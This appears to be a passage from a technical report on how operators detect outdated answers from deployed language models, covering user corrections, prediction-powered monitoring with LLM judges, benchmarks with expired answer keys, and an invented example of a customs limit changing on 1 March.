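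Evidence that a fact has changed can reach a model many months late. *BlindToChange* (October 2026) lists January 2026 as the latest cutoff reported for any model it tested. In October, the training data of a model with that cutoff would still have missed a change made in February, eight months earlier. Some developers don't publish a cutoff. *Asking For An Old Friend* left DeepSeek's models out of its questions on recently amended laws because no reliable public source gave their cutoffs.

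### Corrections from users

Users sometimes tell an assistant that its answer is out of date. Collecting these corrections takes little work, since they are already in the conversation logs. If a correction names the new answer, the operator can look it up.

Most feedback is less helpful. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study, participants described giving vague instructions such as "Improve the flow", and one said they rarely gave feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined real conversations with chatbots and found that user feedback was a noisy signal for training models.

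Corrections are also biased towards changes that many people know about. Suppose an assistant gets 200 questions a day about the pope, half the people asking already know the new name, and 2% of those correct the assistant. The operator receives two corrections a day. Now suppose three people a day ask about a drug whose recommended dose has changed, one in twenty knows the new dose, and 2% of those correct the assistant. The operator can expect one correction about every eleven months.

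Telling a model only that its answer is wrong may not help it fix the answer either. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in responses and simulated users who reacted to them. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the error in 82% of cases without feedback, 85% when the user said only that the response was wrong, and 91% when the user pointed out the problem without giving the answer. These errors were easier to fix than stale answers, since the model could fix most of them unaided. If a model names Francis as the current pope and is told only that this is wrong, it has no newer name in its training and may invent one.

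Some corrections are mistaken or malicious, so an operator shouldn't change an answer after a single complaint. Waiting for several users to give the same new answer is safer, but it delays the signal even further for obscure facts.

### Combining a few human labels with an automatic judge

People can label a small random sample of answers each day, and another language model can judge many more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines the two. In its simplest form, the estimate is

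estimated error = J + (H − J′),

where J is the error rate that the judge finds on unlabelled answers, and H and J′ are the rates that people and the judge find on the labelled ones. The term in brackets corrects for the judge's mistakes. The estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, provided that the human labels are correct and come from the same traffic.

The monitor averages the error over the whole period since it started. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of that average exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

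The researchers tested this on a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering benchmark questions. Each step provided one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 they added harder questions, and the true average error crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at around step 500, compared with around step 530 for human labels alone. The judge therefore saved about 30 human labels, but the alarm still came about 220 steps after the limit was crossed. Better judges led to earlier alarms. With an adaptive setting, the average alarm came at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter judge and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

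This experiment made the questions harder without changing any facts, so a capable judge could recognise the new errors, but a judge with an old cutoff can't recognise stale answers. In the earlier example, an office changed hands and a model's error rate rose from 10% to 12%. Suppose the judge is right about everything else but still marks the previous office-holder as correct. It reports a 10% error rate on both sets of answers, while people find 12% on average, so the estimate is 10% + (12% − 10%) = 12%. The estimate is correct, but all of the increase comes from the human labels.

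Even this outdated judge would make the estimate more precise. Adding 10,000 judged answers to the 500 human labels reduces the standard error from about 1.5 percentage points to about 0.7, because the judge accounts for the ordinary errors and the human labels are needed only to measure how its labels differ from humans'.

The long-run average also delays detection. If the error rises from 10% to 12% after 100 days, the average since the start takes another 100 days to reach 11%. A monitor with a tolerance of one percentage point would not raise an alarm before then.

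An outdated judge is much more harmful when there are no human labels to correct it. It marks the old office-holder's name as right, and if the operator updates the model, the judge marks the new name as wrong. The measured error rate then rises from 10% to 12% on the day of the update.

The operator can give the judge a current reference answer, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. Having the judge only match answers to references may help. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, a judge used a fixed pair of reference answers to sort responses into current, superseded and unclear, and agreed with the final human labels on 185 of 200 responses. The task wasn't trivial for people, since the two human labellers initially agreed on only 76%.

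### Reference answers that have expired

Human labels also go wrong if the labellers use an old answer key. Jiang and colleagues compared the reference answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks with what their search system found in July 2025.

| Benchmark | Released | Reference answers out of date | Current answers marked wrong, across eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
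| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

The last column is the share of these questions on which a model gave the up-to-date answer but the benchmark counted it as wrong. SelfAware, for example, still lists China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong.

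Errors in the search system probably inflate these figures somewhat. BoolQ's 64% is especially hard to trust, because its questions have only two possible answers and random guessing would produce a mismatch half the time. Even so, the India example shows how grading against an old key can mark a stale model's answer right and a current model's answer wrong. An operator who tested an updated model against such a key might conclude that the update had made it worse.

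When marking an answer, labellers therefore need to check any facts in it that can change, and record the date and source. This adds work, but the operator can limit it to questions whose answers are likely to change.

### A rule that changes on 1 March

This example and its numbers are invented. A country exempts parcels from abroad worth up to €150 from customs duty. In January the government announces that the limit will fall to €50 on 1 March. A shopping assistant answers 10,000 queries a day from memory, including 20 about the limit. On 1 March its answer of €150 becomes wrong, but its confidence stays the same.

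The operator uses all five kinds of evidence. One program reads the official journal, and another compares 200 random answers a day with the web. A second model, whose cutoff was the previous autumn, checks every answer. One in ten people who ask about the limit already know the new figure, and one in twenty of those correct the assistant. People use current sources to label 25 random answers a day, and a judge with an old cutoff assesses the rest.

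| Signal | 1 March | By 8 March | By 31 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change notice | January's notice takes effect and flags all 20 answers | Still flags every answer of €150 | Still flags every answer of €150 |
| Comparison with the web | 33% chance that the sample includes the limit, and many pages still give €150 | About 3 such answers checked, and some pages now give €50 | About 12 checked, and most pages give €50 |
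| Second model | Agrees with €150 | Agrees with €150 | Agrees with €150 |
| User corrections | Probably none | Perhaps one | About three |
| Human labels | 5% chance of including the limit | 33% chance | 79% chance |
| Estimated overall error | Up by 0.2 percentage points, too little for an alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The change notice works on the first day only if the program links it to the right questions. If the journal lists the change as an amendment to a numbered regulation and the program finds no match, the web comparison will probably catch it next. But its flags on the limit may be hard to notice among the others. The operator gets roughly 40 flags a day on all subjects if the assistant is about 90% accurate and the lookups are wrong as often as in the earlier example.

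One confirmed flag, or one human label marking €150 as wrong, lets the operator find the other outdated answers by searching the logs for that figure. This works even though the overall error rate has barely moved. But if the labellers use February's answer key, they will mark €150 as correct all month.
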